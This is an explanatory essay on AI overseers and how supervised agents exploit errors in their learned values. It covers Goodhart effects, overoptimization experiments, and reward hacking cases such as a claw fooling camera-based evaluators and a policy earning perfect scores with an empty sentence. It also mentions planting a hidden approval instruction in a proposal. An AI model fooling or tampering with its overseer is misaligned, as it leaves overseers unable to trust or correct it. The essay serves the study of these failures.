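# How AI agents can exploit the learned values of an AI overseer

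## An AI overseer and the agents it supervises

An AI overseer is an AI system that decides what other AI systems, the supervised agents, are rewarded for or allowed to do. Some AI safety researchers have proposed this arrangement for agents whose work people can no longer check themselves. Humans teach the overseer what they value, and it then checks the agents' work on their behalf, at whatever speed and volume the agents produce it.

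People want the agents' work to be good by human values. Let V be how good an outcome really is by those values, which the overseer should represent. Nobody can write V down in full or compute it, so the overseer applies U, a value model that approximates V and is learned from examples, instructions or human feedback. U and V may agree on nearly everything anyone has tested. In cases where they disagree, an agent can do well by U and badly by V, so safety depends on how easily agents come across such cases and how much harm follows.

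### Why people propose AI overseers

Human checking has most visibly begun to fall behind in programming. A programmer who wants to change a company's code normally submits a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the volume of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold from its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown only by half. The share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became thinner, with the share of requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer falling from about 39% to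 about 21%. Late in the period the company began to route some requests through AI review and automatic approval. The study found no sudden drop in quality, but its measures, such as how often engineers reversed a change, miss many defects.

That is one unusually enthusiastic company. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the public code host GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do take place. Adding an AI reviewer does not reliably relieve human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company, and those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up. This correlation could mean that AI review doesn't help, or that the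 most overloaded developers are the ones who use it. Policies vary widely. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from Debian and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request.

Speed causes problems even when a human nominally approves every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of the permission requests it makes before acting in manual mode. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more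 prompts. These figures come from the company that sells the product. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so developers protecting real files may refuse dangerous commands more often, but this does not as easily explain why refusals fell during a session.

More reviewers, or better rested ones, could in principle deal with volume and speed, but difficulty is a separate problem. Expert players already struggle to tell blunders from brilliant moves by the strongest chess and Go programs, and an agent that runs a supply chain or a research programme may act for reasons that no available expert can assess. Researchers call the attempt to supervise such work scalable oversight. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes the aim as supplying training signals for tasks too complex even for experts to evaluate, and adds that the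 approach requires checking work to be easier than producing it. If it is, the overseer need not foresee the whole future or be far more capable than its agents. People could supervise a modest AI system, use its help to supervise a somewhat stronger one, and continue upward, as long as each overseer can catch the mistakes of the agents directly beneath it.

### How the overseer gets its values

One common method uses human comparisons. People look at two outputs and choose the better one, and developers fit U so that the chosen output tends to get the higher score. In the standard version, the model treats each choice as a matter of probability:

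P(person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(a) − U(b))))

Two outputs with equal scores have even odds of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives an output about an 88% chance. Training adjusts U until these probabilities fit people's choices. The data determine U only for outputs similar to those people compared. U still scores other outputs, but those scores depend on how the model happens to generalise.

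Developers can also write down principles and have a language model apply them, as in the method known as Constitutional AI. This saves a great deal of human labour, but it leaves the interpretation to the model. For example, the principle "Respect the dignity of patients" is not enough to decide whom to admit when nine patients arrive at a ward with six free beds. Finally, in imitation, a model learns from a record of human verdicts to predict what a person would say about a new case. It also picks up bad habits from the record. If the people who gave the verdicts never read the appendices, for instance, the model has no basis for learning to give weight to what is in them.

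Real overseers may combine these methods, and two errors add up under any of them. First, the recorded judgments differ from V because people get tired, lack information or cannot foresee consequences. Second, U differs from the recorded judgments because it generalises from a finite number of them. More data of the same kind reduces the second error but does little to correct the first.

### Reward, ranking and permission

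Suppose a health authority appoints an AI overseer to judge proposals for running a large hospital, covering rotas, bed allocation, discharge rules and waiting lists. The overseer has learned U from doctors' and managers' comparisons of several thousand past proposals. The supervised agents write new proposals and carry them out. The overseer's judgment can reach the agents by three routes.

The overseer's score can serve as a reward in training. An agent drafts a proposal, the overseer scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make similar drafts more or less likely. Researchers call the agent in this setting a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. After enough rounds, the policy mostly writes what the overseer scores highly. This can happen even if the agent doesn't want approval or know that an overseer exists.

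Developers already train language models this way, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model acts as judge and supplies the reward. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the method is attractive because it is general. A judge can score work that has no answer key, such as a summary of a long document or a piece of open-ended research, and engineers do not have to build a separate reward function for each task. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, the researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems. A smaller model, which stayed fixed, judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. When the judge worked alone, the trained model's reward kept rising after its answers had begun to get worse, because it was learning to produce wrong solutions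 that the judge accepted. The researchers could see this only because they had an answer key, which they kept out of the training.

They deliberately chose a judge weaker than the policy because they expect that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. A superintelligent overseer, one far more capable than any human, remains hypothetical.

The overseer's judgment can also rank candidate plans. The hospital's agent writes 500 plans for the winter, the overseer scores them all, and the plan with the highest score goes ahead. The agent doesn't have to change, and may write the same mixture of plans tomorrow, because all the selection happens when the top plan is chosen. The outcome depends on whether U is right about that plan. Errors in the other 499 scores matter only if they keep a better plan from winning.

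The overseer's judgment can also act as permission. The agent asks to cancel a clinic, move a nurse or send a letter, and the overseer allows or blocks the action. Claude Code's auto mode is a small working example. Its classifier examines the agent's actions and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. These criteria cover only a small part of what people value, so the classifier is much narrower than the hospital overseer, but it shows how a permission system behaves in use. According to Anthropic, the agent usually responds to a block by finding another way or asking the user, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. Such a limit matters because an agent that can rephrase and resubmit indefinitely needs only one harmful version to score above the pass mark.

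An overseer's role affects how directly agents are pushed towards exploiting its errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, considers "helper" systems that train or check a "main" system. When the helper supplies the reward, training directly encourages the main system to exploit it. A helper that only evaluates the finished system creates no such direct incentive, but some pressure remains, for instance when developers use its verdicts to decide whether to abandon a training run. The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for learned reward models and low to medium for auditing tools, and describes these ratings as subjective.

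### Blind spots and false approvals

Suppose the hospital's overseer learned only from proposals that shortened waiting lists by treating more patients. U came to score short lists highly, which was correct for those proposals. An agent then proposes to write to everyone on the list and remove anyone who does not answer within five days. This would shorten the list by a third in two weeks, but many of the people removed would be old, very ill or have recently moved house, and they would go untreated. The plan scores high on U but low on V.

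The plans that shorten the list by dropping patients form a blind spot, a set of inputs that U rates highly but V rates low. If the overseer accepts one of these plans, that is a false approval.

The same blind spot takes a different form on each route. In training, one draft among thousands happens to include a short reply deadline and scores better than similar drafts. The next version of the policy proposes deadlines slightly more often, those drafts also score well, and eventually most of its proposals contain one. In a ranking, a single such plan among the 500 may come first because its forecast for the waiting list is better than anything treatment could achieve. Under a permission system, the agent asks to send some letters, which looks like routine administration, and a week later asks to close the files of people who did not reply.

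Some invented numbers show why nobody noticed the problem earlier. Suppose human managers would write a plan of this kind once in 10,000 proposals, and the hospital considers fifty proposals a year. The overseer would then see one about every 200 years. A test on 1,000 ordinary proposals would have roughly a 90% chance of including none, and the overseer would pass with an excellent record. An agent that drafts 10,000 proposals from the same mixture has about a 63% chance of producing at least one, and one is enough to exploit the overseer if U scores it above the honest drafts. Training then raises the rate above one in 10,000, because each reward makes the policy more likely to produce such plans.

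Average accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore gives little assurance once something selects for high scores. Such selection tends to favor overestimates, which the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Goodhart's curse. The damage also depends on how much of what people care about is missing from U, and his claim about the fragility of value concerns this factor. The FAR.AI essay points out that the adversary exploiting these errors may be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as stochastic gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step.

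### Fooling the judgment and tampering with the overseer

In all these cases the agent fools the overseer. The overseer runs exactly as its developers built it: it receives a proposal through the normal channel, applies U and reaches a verdict that is wrong according to V. An agent tampers with the overseer if it changes the machinery, for example by editing the stored score from 3 to 9, replacing the file that holds the overseer's parameters, or taking over the server it runs on.

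In a well-known case from an early experiment in reward learning, human evaluators watched through a camera and rewarded a simulated robot claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that the claw only appeared to hold the ball. This fooled the evaluators without altering the camera or the record of rewards. A hospital proposal with false bed counts, or with a hidden sentence that instructs the overseer to approve, would also be an attempt to fool the overseer, because it works through what the overseer reads.

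Tampering is a separate problem, and largely one of computer security. Access controls, isolated hardware and protected logs make it harder. None of them would stop the plan with the five-day deadline, which the agent submits as an ordinary proposal and the overseer approves because of its score.

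## How selecting for approval selects for the overseer's mistakes

When the hospital's agent writes 500 plans and the highest-scoring one goes ahead, both good plans and plans the overseer has overrated have an advantage. No one can tell from the score alone why a plan scored high. Overrated plans have this advantage even if the overseer is right on average.

### The optimizer's curse

The overseer's score for any plan is the plan's true value plus an error:

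U = V + error

Suppose the overseer's errors average zero, so that it overrates plans as much as it underrates them. The score of a plan picked at random is then a fair estimate of its value, but the score of the top-rated plan tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who take such estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed.

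To see why, call the truly best plan B. The winning plan scores at least as high as B, and B's score equals its true value on average, so the winner's average score is at least B's true value. No plan is worth more than B, so the winner's score exceeds its own true value on average whenever errors can affect which plan wins.

In an example from Smith and Winkler, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the error in each estimate follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and all of that is error. The average rises to 1.54 with 10 options and 2.51 with 100, because each extra option is another chance of a large overestimate.

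A trained overseer may give the same plan nearly the same score every time, so its errors need not be random. The randomness comes from which plans the agent happens to write. Averaging eight scores for each plan therefore reduces only the part of the error that varies between readings. If the overseer always overrates plans with short reply deadlines, the average will still be too high.

An overseer's errors are also larger on some kinds of plan than on others, and the highest-scoring plan tends to be of a kind with large errors. Suppose the agent offers five familiar plans, each worth 5, and five unfamiliar plans, each worth −5. The overseer's errors average zero on every plan, but their standard deviation is 1 on the familiar plans and 20 on the unfamiliar ones. One of the bad plans then gets the highest score about four times in five. An overseer probably makes its largest errors on plans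 unlike those in its training data, so choosing by score tends to favour unfamiliar plans.

Smith and Winkler proposed a statistical correction that moves each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it, with uncertain estimates moving furthest. In the example with ten plans, this would sharply lower the scores of the five unfamiliar plans, so a familiar one would be chosen. But the correction requires knowing how large the errors are for each kind of plan. An overseer that is confidently wrong about reply deadlines would report little uncertainty about them, so the correction would barely change the score.

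### Goodhart's curse and its four variants

The optimizer's curse can arise from noise alone. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Yudkowsky's term "Goodhart's curse" combines the two ideas. An agent that optimizes U will tend to end up where U exceeds V, whether the excess comes from noise or from a false lesson the overseer learned, such as that a short waiting list is always good.

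*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways selection can break the link between a measure and a goal.

Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimizer's curse. Selecting for a proxy U also selects for the difference between U and the true value V, so the plan an overseer approves will usually be somewhat worse than the score the overseer gave it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

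In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes plans into a range where the old relationship between U and V no longer holds. Suppose the overseer learned from hospitals that filled between 70% and 85% of their beds, and among these, fuller hospitals treated more patients for the same money. An agent proposes to fill every bed, and the overseer gives the plan a very high score, although emergency patients would wait in corridors. The overseer may have fitted a straight line to a curve that only looked straight in that range. Or the hospital may start to work differently once it has no spare beds, in which case the overseer would be wrong even if it had fitted the old data perfectly.

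Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. Patients who go home early have usually recovered quickly, so an overseer may learn to score early discharge highly. An agent can then raise its score by sending patients home sooner, which doesn't speed their recovery.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with goals of its own and some knowledge of what the overseer rewards. For instance, an agent that favours one supplier could look for plans that score well and also buy from that supplier. The overseer would then serve the agent's goal by picking the highest-scoring plan.

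The variants often occur together, but they differ in how much damage they do. If regressional Goodhart is the only one present and the errors follow a normal distribution, the plan with the highest score still has the best expected result, and choosing from more plans still improves that result. Selection makes the expected result worse only if something else is wrong with U.

### Why selection first helps and then harms

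An invented example shows how the two effects combine. V and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. The average plan has a V of 0. Since V and the error vary equally, V makes up half of any score on average, so a plan with a U of 4 has an expected V of 2. The highest of 100 scores averages 3.55, so the winner's expected V is 1.77.

Now add a blind spot. One proposal in 10,000 has a V of −10 and outscores every ordinary proposal, like the plan to drop patients who miss a five-day deadline. If at least one such proposal is among the candidates, it wins. The chance that there is none among n candidates is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, so the expected V of the winner is:

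(chance of none) × (expected V of the best ordinary plan) − 10 × (chance of at least one)

For 1,000 candidates this is 0.905 × 2.29 − 10 × 0.095, or about 1.12.

| Candidates (n) | Expected V without a blind spot | Chance of at least one blind-spot plan | Expected V with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | −5.3 |

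Expected V peaks at about 1.7 with roughly 200 candidates and falls below zero a little above 2,000. Selection helps at first because even a few candidates are likely to include a good plan and very unlikely to include a blind-spot plan. The gains then shrink. Going from 10 to 100 candidates adds 0.69 to the expected V of the best ordinary plan, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.43. The chance of including a blind-spot plan rises almost tenfold from 10 to 100 candidates and again from 100 to 1,000, and including one lowers V by more than ten points.

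Nobody who watched only the scores would notice the turn, because the winner's U keeps rising throughout.

### When very large errors are common

The example assumes that one of the plans is catastrophic. Even without such a plan, selection can lose its benefit if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this for policies trained on a learned reward with a limit on how far they can move from their starting point.

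The answer depends on the tails of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Tails are light if the chance of an error above x falls at least exponentially as x grows, as with the normal distribution, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is light-tailed and independent of V, relaxing the limit lets the best-scoring policy reach an arbitrarily high V. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward but have no more true value than the policy training started from.

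Suppose a plan scores 20, and V and the error both follow standard normal distributions. A V of 10 with an error of 10 is then vastly more likely than a V of 0 with an error of 20, because two large deviations are more likely than one twice as large. A very high score is therefore good evidence of a high V. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x². An error above 20 now happens once in 400 plans, while a V above 10 still happens about once in 10²³. Almost every plan that scores 20 is then an ordinary plan with a huge error, and picking it is no better than picking at random.

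In this heavy-tailed case, the winner's expected V returns to the average of 0 rather than falling to −5.3 as in the worked example, because a plan with a huge error is otherwise typical. Blind spots are worse because the error depends on V. The reply deadline that raises the plan's score also harms the patients.

Kwa and colleagues adapted a search method to measure the tails of reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They warn, however, that heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world, so future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed error. Light tails also offer this protection only while errors are independent of V, and a blind spot violates that condition.

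### Measuring the rise and fall

To test these ideas, researchers need a measure of how strongly something selects for a high score. For a ranking they can count the candidates. For a trained policy they usually use KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy π has moved from its starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The result, measured in nats, is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. Choosing the best of n candidates also defines a policy, and its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 8.2 for 10,000. In the worked example, a policy that wrote only blind-spot plans would be about 9.2 nats from its starting point, because those plans began at one in 10,000 and ln 10,000 is about 9.2. Developers often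 penalise KL divergence during training to keep a policy close to its starting point.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this measure to trace how true quality changes under increasing pressure. The experiments used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, which are now several generations old. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score, which was not used in the optimization.

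The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the curve then bends down. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying various shapes, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence for them. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it still predicted the results for up to 60,000.

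As reward models grew larger, β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. With only two policy sizes compared, this is weak evidence that a more capable agent exploits a fixed overseer no faster than a less capable one.

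Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same change in quality. A distance of 10 nats can therefore mean strong optimization pressure under best-of-n but mild pressure under reinforcement learning.

If the proxy differed from the gold standard only by normal, independent noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, as in the worked example without its blind spot. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart from models this weak, and they caution that their curves may no longer hold once models can manipulate a reward model deliberately. Their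 experiment also leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want.

### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from its start, the best achievable gain in true value is roughly proportional to:

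√(min(ln M, K))

This formula comes from two limits. In the theoretical model, the true values of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so a policy that moves K nats from its starting point can raise the expected true value by at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest, so no policy can do better in expectation than choosing the best of those 2M. The expected value of the best of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so once K exceeds roughly ln M, more optimization can't raise the expected true value any further.

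Extra data therefore helps slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles ln M, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. The amount of data also limits how much selection is safe. For best-of-n, K grows like ln n, so the number of candidates worth comparing grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons used to train the overseer.

The experiments used newer models than the 2022 work. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those labels. They took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, chose responses by proxy score, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any level of selection. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these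 peaks, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

A formula with plain ln M did nearly as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%, and slightly better with noisy labels. The experiments therefore show that returns to data diminish steeply, but they are less decisive about the exact curve. They also involved choosing and reweighting existing responses, without training any policy, and again used a model in place of people. The theory limits how much selection can gain but not how much it can lose, because it assumes independent, normally distributed values, and nothing under that assumption corresponds to a blind spot with a V of −10.

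### Scores near the maximum, answers still wrong

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar progression in more recent language models. Early in training, high reward correlates with real quality. Later, the policy produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, and superficial features largely determine the score. According to the survey, the model learns to look good without doing the task, so the failure rarely looks like a total collapse.

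In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) observed both polished failure and collapse. They studied process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Such a model resembles an overseer that reads an agent's reasoning line by line, which might seem harder to fool. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. They also checked the answers but did not use the results in training.

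With a reward model called Skywork, the average score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The trained model wrote elaborate solutions that sounded mathematical but were wrong. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions rephrased without changing their mathematical content. The average score on new problems dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training. By this measure, style accounted for 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% survived rephrasing but can't be credited to good mathematics, since hardly any of the answers were correct.

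With a second reward model, from the Qwen family, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward model checks each step for errors, and a solution's score is that of its worst step. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step, so it gets a perfect score.

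The same Qwen reward model had resisted a different attack. The researchers searched for strings of text that would raise its score on flawed solutions and failed, although strings of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the smaller Skywork model's score from 0.237 to 0.954. The search could only add text to the flawed solutions, whereas reinforcement learning could change the whole answer, and the highest-scoring answer it produced was empty. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that a judge will hold up when an agent can search in other ways.

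These results probably exaggerate how quickly a capable agent would go wrong. A model this small could solve hardly any AIME problems, so it could earn little reward from honest work and much more by exploiting the reward model's errors. A stronger policy could have earned some of its score with correct solutions. In the debate experiments at Google DeepMind, which are closer to that situation, a policy improved before its answers began to get worse.

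### Whether "proxy" describes the fault

Researchers usually call U a proxy for V, but the word arguably misplaces the fault. It suggests that developers chose to measure the wrong thing, as a university does when it counts publications instead of judging research. An overseer that learned from people's judgments of whole plans may have been trained to measure the right thing and still get some cases wrong. In other cases, the score may be reasonable and the fault may lie in the agent's environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases with a flawed reward and cases in which the agent exploits a bug or an omission in its environment. If the hospital's software lets an agent mark patients as treated without an appointment, the obvious remedy is to fix the software.

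The distinction matters for repairs, but *AI Finds A Way* acknowledges that the boundary between the categories is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment define the task together. The distinction makes no difference to selection, because a plan with an inflated score wins whether the inflation comes from a missing value, a misjudged case or a false entry in the patient records.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes proxies that leave out some of the features that matter, proxies that include them all but weigh them wrongly, and proxies that track something else that tends to accompany them. Neth mainly studies the first kind. An earlier theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows that when resources are limited and optimization runs to its end, each omitted feature falls to its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the optimizer could reduce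 it to get more of something the proxy counts.

Whether this leaves people worse off depends on where they started. In one of Neth's examples, true value is the sum of two goods, x and y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. The proxy counts only x, so maximizing it raises x to about 4.25 and leaves y at 0, for a true value of about 4.25. That is a drop from 6 if both goods began at 3, but a slight rise from 4 if both began at 2. Dividing the resources evenly would have produced a true value of about 6.64.

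Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature that the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and if every possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. When it holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition seems plausible for a hospital, where no reduction in waiting times would make up for having no patient safety at all. But the result covers only the end point of optimization, so a hospital can't use it to predict how many rounds of training, or how many candidate plans, it would take for quality to start falling.

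An imperfect score isn't enough to predict a disaster either. Under a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, a proxy is "hackable" if it ever scores one policy above another that is truly better. Aouad and colleagues note that a proxy is unhackable only under very restrictive conditions, so nearly every realistic overseer is hackable. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that optimizing a hackable proxy does not necessarily produce a harmful policy, let alone a catastrophic one. In the worked example, changing the blind spot's V from −10 to 0 raises the expected V with 10,000 candidates from −5.3 to 1.0, even though the overseer is still hackable.

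## What the fragility of value adds to the problem

In the worked example of selection among many plans, approving a single blind-spot plan was very harmful because that plan had an assumed V of −10. The arithmetic of selection doesn't explain why an overrated plan should be so bad. Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile offers a reason, but it doesn't explain why agents would come across such plans.

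### Yudkowsky's argument

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future shaped by powerful minds according to their own goals will contain almost nothing of worth unless those goals inherit human values reliably and in detail. His best-known example is boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of human value except this. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time, because it doesn't see repetition as a loss.

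Yudkowsky gives two more examples. A mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not the events those feelings are about, so it could feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. Or a mind might value everything except conscious experience, and fill the universe with real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He admits he doesn't know whether a mind without consciousness could do this.

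Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would not notice and correct the mistake, because it would need a standard by which the change was an improvement, and it lacks the human standard. It also would not acquire boredom just because boredom is useful. An agent has to explore to find good options, but most possible agents would explore only as much as that requires and then repeat the best option they had found.

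Yudkowsky claims that more than one possible omission would be ruinous, not that every omission would be. He supports this with thought experiments and refers readers to his earlier posts for most of the argument. The essay therefore gives no way to estimate how likely a given error in an overseer's values is to be ruinous.

He also separates fragility from complexity: "Value isn't just complicated, it's fragile." Value is complex if no short description captures it. Suppose value were the sum of 1,000 independent components, each contributing 0.1% of the total. It would be complex, but an agent that ignored one component would lose only 0.1%. Now suppose value were the product of two quantities, such as how much happens and how much of it anyone experiences. It would be easy to describe but fragile, because the total is zero if either quantity is zero. A learned model of complex value is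 likely to leave something out, and if that value is also fragile, the omission can lose most or all of it.

### How much optimization the argument assumes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has stated the claim more carefully. He considers two agents whose values still differ slightly after each has reflected on them. Value is fragile if, when one agent optimizes the future very intensely, we should expect the result to have little value by the other's standards.

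Carlsmith separates the fragility of value from the question of whether similar people would reach the same values on reflection. Even if they all did, value could still be fragile between agents that didn't converge. He guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often converge, and says he wouldn't be surprised if the ideal futures of many other people were very good by his own standards.

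The most important word in Carlsmith's definition is "intensely". People discussing AI risk often picture an agent that wants ever more resources, cares about the whole future and judges actions only by their outcomes. Carlsmith treats each of these traits as a further assumption. For instance, an agent might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources, and so have much less reason to take the rest.

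He also thinks that the usual example of an AI that wants only paperclips makes fragility look too obvious, because that goal is very different from human values, not slightly different. Two slightly different ideas of helpfulness and honesty would lead to much the same behaviour in ordinary circumstances. Something else has to make the behaviour diverge, and extreme optimization could do so through extremal Goodhart. Even then, some differences in values are harmless. If one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants at least one, the first agent's ideal future fully satisfies the second.

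The hospital that picks the best of 500 plans is far below this intensity. The fragility of value does not imply that slight errors in the overseer's values would make the hospital's services worthless. It applies more directly if overseers come to approve the work of many agents, across much of the economy and for a long time, so that the same error shapes a large part of the future. But a serious false approval can happen at a much smaller scale, since even an ordinary administrator could think of removing patients who miss a five-day deadline.

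### From fragility to exploitation

Four claims have to hold before the fragility of value leads to agents exploiting an overseer at great cost:

1. U omits or distorts something that matters to V.
2. The resulting error affects inputs that the agents can produce.
3. Training or selection finds those inputs.
4. Approving them does great harm.

The deadline plan satisfies all four conditions, but an error in U can satisfy some and not others. U might give an absurdly high score to a long string of random characters, which does no harm if agents must fill in a standard form. Another error might affect only one in a trillion of the plans agents propose, so a search of 10,000 would almost certainly miss it. Or U might slightly overrate elegant prose, which agents would discover quickly but which would do the hospital little harm.

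Complexity makes an error in U more likely, and fragility makes the error more harmful. Neither determines how often agents write bad plans, how many plans the overseer compares, or how strongly training reinforces a success. In the worked example, changing the blind-spot plan's V from −10 to 0 would not change the chance of finding such a plan.

An overseer's learned values are likely to leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares reward functions with contracts. Contracts routinely leave circumstances uncovered, because covering them all would be impossible or too costly, and the parties often expect to renegotiate as they learn more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers are likewise routinely unable to specify a perfect reward, and that they should plan for a lasting gap between what an AI system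 pursues and what people want. People can avoid writing everything down by having an overseer learn from examples, but they can't supply examples of circumstances that nobody has foreseen.

### Graders of simple goals

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that a grader, meaning any component that scores plans, wouldn't be much safer if its goal were simple. This suggests that the complexity of human values isn't the reason agents can exploit graders. In his example, the grader only has to judge how many diamonds a plan would produce, and the agent's main or only aim is a high evaluation, an arrangement he calls grader optimization.

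The grader might be a group of people who deliberate about each plan for thousands of years. Some possible plans would impair their judgment and lead them to write down an enormous score. Or the grader might be a computer model that counts the diamonds in existence a century from now. The search would favour plans the model is wrong about, or plans that produce diamonds just in time for the count and do not preserve them afterwards. If the grader relies on a learned concept of a diamond, the search would favour plans that produce whatever objects activate that concept most strongly, whether or not they are diamonds.

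Turner expects the same trouble when the goal is petting dogs, planting flowers or moving a single strawberry. He infers that most of the difficulty comes from asking an agent to maximize a grader's output, whatever the goal. His argument concerns a superintelligent agent searching a huge space of plans, and nobody has tested it at that scale.

Smaller cases support the same conclusion. The simulated robot claw only had to grasp a ball, yet it learned to deceive the evaluators. In the experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, the true goal was a correct answer to a mathematics problem, which has no neglected dimension comparable to boredom. A policy still earned perfect scores while getting every answer wrong.

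Turner's list also includes tic-tac-toe, where the point is less convincing. A short program can check exactly who won a finished game, so an agent would have to tamper with the program or its inputs to cheat. An answer key allows the same kind of check in mathematics. Some simple goals can be checked exactly, but nobody can write an exact check for everything people value. Complexity therefore contributes to exploitability because developers have to rely on a learned judge instead. A simple goal also offers little protection if a learned judge evaluates it.

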